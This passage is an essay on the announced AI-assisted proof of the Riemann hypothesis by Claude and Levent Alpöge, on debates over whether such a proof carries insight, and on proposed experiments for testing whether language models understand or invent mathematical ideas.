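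At a repeated root, both a polynomial and its derivative are zero. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so number theorists had no counterpart to repeated roots that they could use on the zeta function itself. The new proof gets one from theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. According to Alpöge, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), each lift in a chain mimics a repeated root. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, which means about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

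Alpöge takes credit for combining two ideas from a toy problem and for guiding the work to a setting where they might apply, but says that Claude "far outpaced" him after that. He admits he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the proof requires. His timeline covers less than six weeks and begins on 6 October with what Mowshowitz describes as an announcement by OpenAI. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated roots. If he is right, an idea from OpenAI's model reached Claude because he saw what it resembled.

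This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that develops Claude. Claude also compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that his descriptions of the parts he knows least might make no sense. His frankness about what he doesn't understand makes his general picture believable, but we can't tell from it exactly who thought of what.

### From a ceiling to the hypothesis

Bartosz Naskręcki has mapped the argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It concerns a sum over powers of primes. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and define

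*G*(*x*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*x*/*n* − 1) − (*x* log *x* − (1 + γ)*x*),

where *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *x*, logarithms are natural and γ is about 0.577. The last bracket is what the sum should come to on average, so *G* measures how far the primes stray from it. When *x* is a million, the sum is about 12.2 million, and the Riemann hypothesis keeps *G* between −50 and 50.

The hard part of the proof shows that, for any small ε, a positively weighted combination of sums like *G* stays below *x*^(1/2+9ε) throughout windows from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of *Y*. A window that started at a million would end at a billion.

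A ceiling on the combination is enough, even without a lower limit. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. Its wave would have a height of about *x*^0.6 and would rise as often as it fell, so in a late enough window it should exceed a ceiling of *x*^0.55. Waves from other zeros could hide the peaks, so the proof takes high derivatives of a transform of the sums, which pick out that zero. Because the weights are positive, the zero's contributions can't cancel each other. So no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. The zeros other than −2, −4 and so on come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2, so none of them has a real part less than 1/2 either.

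Lean has checked this deduction separately, assuming the ceiling holds. Edmund Landau used one-sided bounds in a similar way more than a century ago. The new mathematics is in the proof of the ceiling, which relies on the chains of theta lifts and on deep results about the symmetries of number systems.

### What people can explain so far

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he wrote the guide with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality that serves as the ceiling and from two other estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them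 outright.

Other accounts have the same gap or take similar steps on trust. McBurnett mentions a 73-page version by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted by Claude, which lists the steps it takes on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shortens the deduction so that it uses the sums only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It also restates the remaining estimate in coordinate-free form, but doesn't derive the arithmetic bound.

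Buzzard's remark that we don't even know why the theorem is true appeared four days after the announcement, and it now needs some qualification. People can explain why the hypothesis follows from the ceiling. The analogy with Stepanov also gives some reason to hope for a ceiling, since repeated roots limit the number of solutions. Neither account explains why a chain of √*X* theta lifts should produce a ceiling. Specialists are paying attention, though. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, an expert on automorphic forms, talk about the proof.

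The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, an edition meant for reading has about 300,000 lines, and a compact edition, which passed six checkers, has about 76,000. Reading the longer edition at one line per second would take three and a half days. Within five days, more than 98 per cent of the original lines had turned out to be unnecessary, so the length of the first version is a very poor guide to how many ideas the proof needs.

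Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought on 24 November that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Williams also quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. From what readers have mapped, the proof seems closer to a new connection, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already. By the end of November there was a little evidence that others could use the proof's method. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom had extended it to similar functions for whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. Alpöge had predicted an extension of this kind, so it is a fairly short step. An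 application to a question unrelated to zeta functions would be much stronger evidence.

### Does a proof have to be readable?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it matters whether people can understand a proof. They think a proof is special because it gives you reasons to believe a theorem that don't rest on anyone's word. In principle, you can go through it yourself. To do that, you have to be able to understand it, and for a community to agree on it, its members have to be able to share it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard of certainty, but suggest that the large number of AI-written ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

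The point about relying on someone's word is a weak objection to Alpöge's proof. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and run a checker on it. They then have to trust the software, but most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem trust a small number of specialists.

De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about ideas. Like Bessis, they observe that a proof used to be evidence that someone had grasped the ideas behind it, because for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the insights that make it true. Alpöge released a correct proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so we can't infer from the proof that he, at least, had grasped those insights.

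Readability doesn't guarantee insight either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo hurriedly released a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, which he said was far from ready. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People could read and discuss the manuscript, but they could not learn from it why the hypothesis is true.

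Ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, 25 Fields Medallists warned that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska also signed it. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The signers worry that solutions now come out too fast for anyone to write them up properly and pick out the new ideas, and that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

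The declaration refers to "AI-conceived ideas", so it doesn't deny that machines have ideas, but it argues that these will never be "fully alive" unless mathematicians choose to develop them. A signer could therefore believe that Alpöge's proof is full of insight and still object to how he released it.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, did not sign. The mathematician Timothy Nguyen has replied to worries like these that standards of understanding change, and that a community can learn to interpret a machine's proof. Events since 20 November somewhat support his second point, because people produced guides, maps and a far shorter proof within days. However, AI drafted much of this material, so a readable guide doesn't yet show that a person has understood the proof. As for his first point, standards can change because people have found a better kind of understanding, but also because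 they have stopped asking for something they used to want.

### Two older proofs that few people have read

Both kinds of change seem to have happened with the four-colour theorem. The plan of Appel and Haken's proof is easy to follow. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions and proved that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that, for every arrangement on the list, a four-colouring of a smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map, so the smallest map that needs five colours can't exist. A computer carried out the second step. Most mathematicians came to accept such computations, and dividing a problem into cases for a machine is now a familiar method. But fifty years later, nobody can explain why every arrangement on the list works, except by checking each one.

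The part of the four-colour theorem's proof that people haven't read is a long list of similar checks, and there is little reason to expect an undiscovered idea in the eight-hundredth. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis differs because the unread part is where the main difficulty lies. Naskręcki's map shows general results about automorphic forms in that part, and a specialist who studied them could reasonably expect to learn something.

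The classification of finite simple groups is a closer comparison. All finite groups are built from these groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification in articles totaling well over 10,000 pages, and hardly anyone has read them all. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but the proof of one large case turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a two-volume proof of more than 1,200 pages.

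A proof can contain plenty of insight even if no single person has read all of it. The mathematicians who wrote the classification understood their own parts, and they invented methods that other group theorists went on to use. The insight is spread over many people, some of whom have died, and mathematicians have spent decades on a shorter second version partly so that the knowledge isn't lost. Alpöge's proof is a more extreme case, because large parts of it had no human author who understood them.

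### What "no insight" could mean

People who call Alpöge's proof empty could mean that it contains no insight, that it contains insight nobody has extracted yet, or that Claude had insight that it didn't convey.

The claim that the proof contains no insight is hard to defend. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated roots, an idea that fits into one sentence, and Axiom's extension suggests that the method works for more than one function. Someone who agrees with Collas that understanding has to be rebuilt in each reader could answer that no text contains insight until a person has understood it. That use of the word is consistent, but it applies equally to a brilliant manuscript left unread since its author's death, so it isn't an objection to Alpöge's proof in particular.

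The claim that people have yet to extract the insight fits the evidence best, at least for the ceiling. It could still be wrong, because specialists might work through the shortened proof and find that the ceiling depends on an enormous calculation that happened to come out right, which would leave little to extract. Explaining the ceiling may also take more than extraction. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that a real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup. If that is right, the people who eventually explain the ceiling will have to invent concepts that the 17 million lines do not contain, and will contribute some of the insight in the textbook version themselves.

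Whether Claude had insight is harder to judge. The suggestion to use √*X* theta lifts looks like a key idea, and Alpöge, who knew the problem well, did not expect it. But we can't tell from the story how many worse suggestions came before it. The work may also have involved many separate runs of the model, and possibly none of them considered the whole argument at once. If so, Claude supplied many good ideas but had no understanding of the whole proof to convey.

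The unreadable write-up is weaker evidence against Claude than it appears. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2, which is like what the referees complained about in First Proof. But Alpöge was enjoying the length, so the document doesn't show how well Claude could have explained the proof to someone who wanted to learn from it. When Rubinstein asked for an explanation, Claude and two other systems helped him produce 164 pages in about a day. Those pages explained the deduction but not the ceiling, where an explanation would have been most valuable.

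Sernau's version is better evidence that Claude can work with the ideas in the proof, because making a proof 58 times shorter while keeping it correct normally requires some understanding of what its parts do. However, some of the shortening may have been mechanical, since a program can merge repeated passages without knowing what they mean. Sernau and his colleagues also took part in the work.

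## What would a decisive test look like?

It is hard to judge whether Claude had insight into the Riemann hypothesis, partly because nobody said in advance what would count as evidence of it. Once the proof came out, an optimist could point to the chain of theta lifts as evidence, and a sceptic could reply that its components were already known.

A test can be decisive only if those who think language models can reach this kind of insight and those who doubt it predict different results before anyone runs it. The material must be new to the model. The organisers must count failed attempts and record all human help, including who chose the problem and who decided which attempts to continue. Experts must also attempt the same task, so that a model isn't faulted for failing at something nobody can do.

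Proving a famous conjecture is an excellent test of whether a model can prove theorems but a poor test of insight, because someone who thinks models only recombine old ideas can still expect enough recombination and checking to produce a proof. Companies also rarely report their failures, and we know about Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof mainly from his own account. Evidence about the ideas arrives late, too. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), independent researchers expect that understanding the Riemann proof may take years.

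Einstein once described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions from the axioms. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to the assumptions behind general relativity. This prediction suits a decisive test because one clean success at the jump would refute it. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do the theory's deductive work if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also argues that Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by compressing data.

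Researchers can check whether a model is relying on memory by comparing its results on old and recent texts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses a language model from 2024 to pick out the main results of mathematics papers, then does the same for papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026. If the model had succeeded by remembering papers, it would do worse on the recent ones.

### Asking a model from 1930 for Turing's idea

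To test whether a model can find a key idea, researchers can train it only on texts written before people had that idea. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. For theoretical computer science, the obvious target is Turing's 1936 definition of computation, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions as a possible test. If Gangloff's argument is right, such a model would fail, because Turing had to define a new kind of object. Someone who thinks that compressing text produces concepts should expect a good enough model to succeed at least sometimes.

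Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, even without the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, but about as well on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues have not reported asking Talkie for Turing's idea.

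Michael Hla tried something similar in physics by training a model only on data from before 1900, as the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it and mostly imitated the language of old physics books.

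We can conclude little from a failure like this, because date-limited models are weak at nearly everything. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is hard to fix because old text is scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Much of the text also comes from poor scans. In their experiments, models trained on uncorrected scans reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation.

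A success would be suspect because the model might have learned the answer from later text. Talkie knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, so some later text must have slipped into its training data. Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie needs an average of 1.14 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for text from after it. But an average can't rule out a few leaked pages about Turing. Modern knowledge could also have entered during later training, when Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Starting from a modern model would be worse. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites Underwood and colleagues, who argue that neither instructions nor fine-tuning can rid a model of later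 knowledge.

The question can also reveal too much of the answer. Asking for a mathematical definition of what a clerk with a rulebook can compute supplies half of Turing's idea. A fairer question is the one Hilbert posed in the 1920s, whether some method can decide if any given statement of formal logic is provable. The graders should accept any equivalent answer, because Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion as Turing in 1936 using a very different definition.

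In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make three existing models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, forget 20 famous algorithms. They trained each model to stop revealing anything about one algorithm at a time, then set programming tasks that called for that algorithm, with 128 attempts per model. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model reinvented the algorithm without a hint. Given a step-by-step explanation, two of the models succeeded on all 20 at least once.

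One of the nine failures is especially interesting because the program is so short. Suppose one candidate has more than half the votes in a long list, and you want to find out who it is in a single pass while remembering almost nothing. You can do this by cancelling pairs of votes that name different candidates. Each pair contains at most one vote for the winner, so the winner still has a majority of whatever is left. You need to remember only one name and a count. The three models could write this program, and one of them did so correctly every time after reading the explanation, but none came up with the idea in 384 total attempts without a hint.

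Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because the models may have kept some memory of the algorithms. This is right only if the forgetting did no other damage. The models' successes with explanations show that they could still program, but following an explanation doesn't require invention, so the ability to invent may not have been intact. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about the systems that proved famous conjectures.

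To test those systems, researchers could freeze one now and wait. In 2030, say, they would choose a concept that mathematicians had introduced since the freeze and give the model the questions people had been asking before the concept was introduced. The concept would certainly be new to the model. Apart from the wait, a drawback is that AI will have contributed to much of the mathematics of those years, so it will be harder to tell what people could have done alone.

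*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a quicker alternative, which is to build artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether an AI system can invent simple theories of them. It describes one such experiment, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model came up with a different wrong law for each. Mathematicians could run the same kind of test with a set of rules that nobody has studied.

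If a model with no sign of leakage defined something equivalent to Turing's machine, that would refute the claim that models can never come up with a new kind of object. A failure would count against models only if the model tested could do the rest of Turing's work, which organisers could check by giving it his definition and asking it to prove his main theorems.

### Which changes break the theorem?

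A model can repeat a good explanation it has read, so a decisive test should do more than ask why a theorem holds. It should also change the theorem and ask whether it is still true, since someone who knows why the original holds should be able to tell which changes would make it false.

If you remove one black and one white square from a chessboard, dominoes can always cover the rest. If you remove two of each, they sometimes can't. Suppose the two missing white squares are the only neighbours of a black corner, and the two missing black squares are somewhere else. No domino can then cover the corner. Someone who has learned only to compare colours might still say the board can be covered, because the colours balance. To get this right, you have to know that equal numbers remove only one obstacle, and that the proof for two missing squares also relies on a closed path through every square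 of the board.

In a decisive test, organisers would take a theorem new to the model and write, say, 20 altered versions. They might drop an assumption in one version and change a number in another. Lean would check a proof or counterexample for each version, so the right answers would not be in dispute. The model would state its reason first, then predict which versions fail. Random guessing would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right.

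A strong model could do well by proving or refuting each version from scratch. To distinguish this from insight into why the theorem holds, organisers could give the model's stated reason, without the proof, to mathematics students and ask them for quick predictions. If the students predict better with the reason than without it, it contains something useful. An expert's reason for the same theorem would show how much help to expect. If the model predicts well but its reason helps nobody, it probably relies on something it cannot describe, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. If the model gives a good reason but predicts badly, the sceptics are right about that theorem.

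Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the first half of this test in *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*. They asked two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, to name the core techniques needed for competition problems. The models had to answer without long reasoning, because otherwise they tend to work out the whole proof and then summarise it. A third model judged the answers mostly vague, with one or two easy ideas included but more central ones missing. This is fairly weak evidence, since the models are old by current standards and couldn't use long reasoning, their main way of solving problems. The experiment also didn't include altered theorems.

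Wang and colleagues noticed that when one model wrote a proof of a standard theorem in topology, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply where a core technique came in and stayed low through the routine steps. This pattern could help organisers find the parts of a proof worth asking about.

### One new proof, then new problems

People, not the model, applied the unit distance idea to sums and products. To test whether a model can do this itself, organisers would give it one new proof and a set of unsolved problems, some that need the same idea in a different setting and others unrelated to it. Experts who know the proof would have to write the related problems before seeing what any model can do.

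The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of problems. In some runs the model should read the theorem's proof, in some only its statement, and in some an unrelated proof of the same length. Suppose the model solves 4 of 20 related problems after reading only the statement, 5 after the unrelated proof and 14 after the real one. If the real proof doesn't also help on unrelated problems, the model has almost certainly applied the proof's idea to the related ones. If both proofs help equally, the model has probably just picked up some notation or a habit of writing proofs.

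*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that models proved more when they could first read verified proofs that models had written earlier. This is the effect the test is meant to detect, but examples of working Lean code help models write Lean as well as find ideas.

Extra computing time can also produce a false success, because a system that stores and retrieves old results often makes more attempts. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a test of Lego-Prover, an earlier system that collected lemmas for later use. Other researchers gave Lego-Prover and its competitors the same computing budget and found no clear evidence that it reused lemmas effectively or benefited from them.

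Talkie allows a version of the test in which the material is new, or very nearly so. Levine and colleagues gave it several example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. One example function encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie produced the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small success at transferring an idea, since the model had to use the fact that subtraction undoes addition. All its correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to the examples, and it did far worse than models trained on the web. Its results are improving slowly as the models get larger.

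Experts should take the same test, though not on the same scale. Even a good mathematician may need weeks to see what else a new proof can be used for, so finding nothing in an hour doesn't show that a model is worse than people unless they do better in the same time.

### Do other people use the definitions?

Asvin G. wrote that the AI systems of early 2026 work on a problem with a fixed set of concepts, and could not yet create a new one partway through, as Euler did. If Moshkovitz is right about the code in the Unique Games proof, this may already be out of date. But Asvin G. also says that a concept that helps with only one problem is closer to a trick. A test therefore has to check whether a new definition helps with other problems.

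One way to measure this is to ask a model for new definitions, rewrite a library such as Mathlib with them, and see how much shorter it gets. The definitions themselves have to count towards the length, as an example from Aksenov and colleagues shows. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if you had a symbol for each square, you could write any number with at most four symbols. But for numbers below a million, you would need almost a thousand new symbols. With 1 and just five new symbols, for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, you can write any of these numbers using at most 54 symbols. The squares make numbers shorter to write, but there are too many of them to be worth learning.

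A model could shorten the library just by abbreviating phrases that recur in it, so organisers should also measure how much its changes shorten theorems that people add later. Aksenov and colleagues suggest a further measure, similar to a search engine's ranking of web pages, in which an entry scores highly if other high-scoring mathematics depends on it.

Parts of this have been easier to try than the whole. *DreamProver* describes a system that merges and prunes its lemmas into a lasting library, and reports that the library helps it prove later theorems. But lemmas are statements about existing concepts. In the experiment on learning from earlier proofs, the researchers checked whether a model could rediscover the important properties of some topological notions that Mathlib lacks, but they chose the notions themselves.

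A shorter library also isn't necessarily better, so the test needs mathematicians too. Organisers could submit a model's definitions to Mathlib alongside human-written ones, hide who wrote which, and count how often other contributors use each over the next few years. They would have to count use by AI systems separately, because models could adopt thousands of one another's definitions.

A few years may be too short to judge whether a definition is useful. Avigad points out that Riemann's work on the zeta function made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the average spacing of the primes. Their proofs came in 1896, 37 years after Riemann's paper. If contributors soon take up a model's definitions as often as those written by people, that is good evidence that models form useful concepts. If they don't, the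 definitions may be bad, or it may be too early to tell.

### A trial with readers

Researchers can compare explanations in a randomized trial, as they do medical treatments. Half the readers, chosen at random, get a model's exposition of a proof and the other half get an expert's, without being told which they have. All of them then try to solve new problems that need the proof's main idea.

How many readers would this take? Suppose the two groups' true average scores differ by *d* standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

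*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

readers. If *d* is 1/2, the formula gives 63, and a more exact calculation gives 64. A difference of this size means that the average reader in the better group outscores about 69 per cent of the other group. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 400 readers in each group.

Recruiting 128 suitable readers would be manageable for an experiment on school algebra, but that many may not exist for one on automorphic forms. Organisers would do better to choose theorems that graduate students can follow. They would also need several theorems, because with only one they would be comparing two texts, and the expert's might be unusually poor. With eight theorems, eight people in each group could read about each one. Each group would need somewhat more than 64 people, since the texts vary as well as the readers.

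Nobody seems to have published such a trial for research-level proofs. The First Proof referees rated exposition, but a referee who already knows the subject can't easily tell what a student would learn. Research on teaching has come closer in some ways. Avigad describes interviews in which Liping Ma asked Chinese and American teachers to solve elementary problems and explain how they would teach them. Ma concluded that the Chinese teachers understood the mathematics more deeply and flexibly. Her study separated explaining from solving, but it examined what the teachers said, not what their pupils could do afterwards.

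A trial can go wrong if readers ask a chatbot for help or experts use one to write their expositions. If someone picks the best of 50 drafts from a model, the trial also measures that person's judgement. Longer texts may teach more just because people spend longer on them, so experts and models should have the same word limit, and all readers should have the same amount of time.

If the model's readers do as well as the expert's, this is evidence that models can pass understanding on. But a trial with 64 readers per group that finds no difference is compatible with a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. If the model's readers do clearly worse, we still need to know why. If the model had correctly predicted which altered theorems fail, it would have shown that it knew the reason, so the fault would lie in its writing. A good result for the readers doesn't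 show whether the model understands, because people also learn from textbooks.

### Could any behaviour settle the question?

Some philosophers would say that a model could pass all these tests and still understand nothing. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write perfect answers. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

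The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the whole book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand. His critics think this only hides a second system inside his head. The two sides have different intuitions about the same case, and seeing more behaviour wouldn't change either side's view.

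In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, it looks up a stored conversation that begins with what has been said so far and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person for an hour, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

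He was right about that, but no real machine could work this way. With 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible questions of 100 characters. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the table would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has far less storage than that, so when it solves many problems that nobody had written down before, it must be using something more general than a table. It could still have memorised a small set of standard variations, so the altered theorems and related problems have to be too varied for anyone to list in advance.

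If Block is right that how a system gets its answers matters, a test should also examine what happens inside the system. Researchers can sometimes do this. Nanda and colleagues, for example, watched a network replace memorised sums with a general method. Researchers don't yet have the tools to do the same for a research-level proof.

Searle's objection is different because it would apply however the program worked. If understanding is something beyond a model's abilities and the mechanism behind them, no experiment on the model can detect it. On Avigad's account, understanding is nothing beyond these, so the tests concern understanding itself. Someone who sides with Searle can still accept every result about what models can do and what readers learn from them, but has to explain how we know that other people understand mathematics, since we judge them by their answers too. Searle replied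 that other people have brains like ours. That is a reason to trust their answers more than a machine's, but it doesn't explain what the machine lacks.
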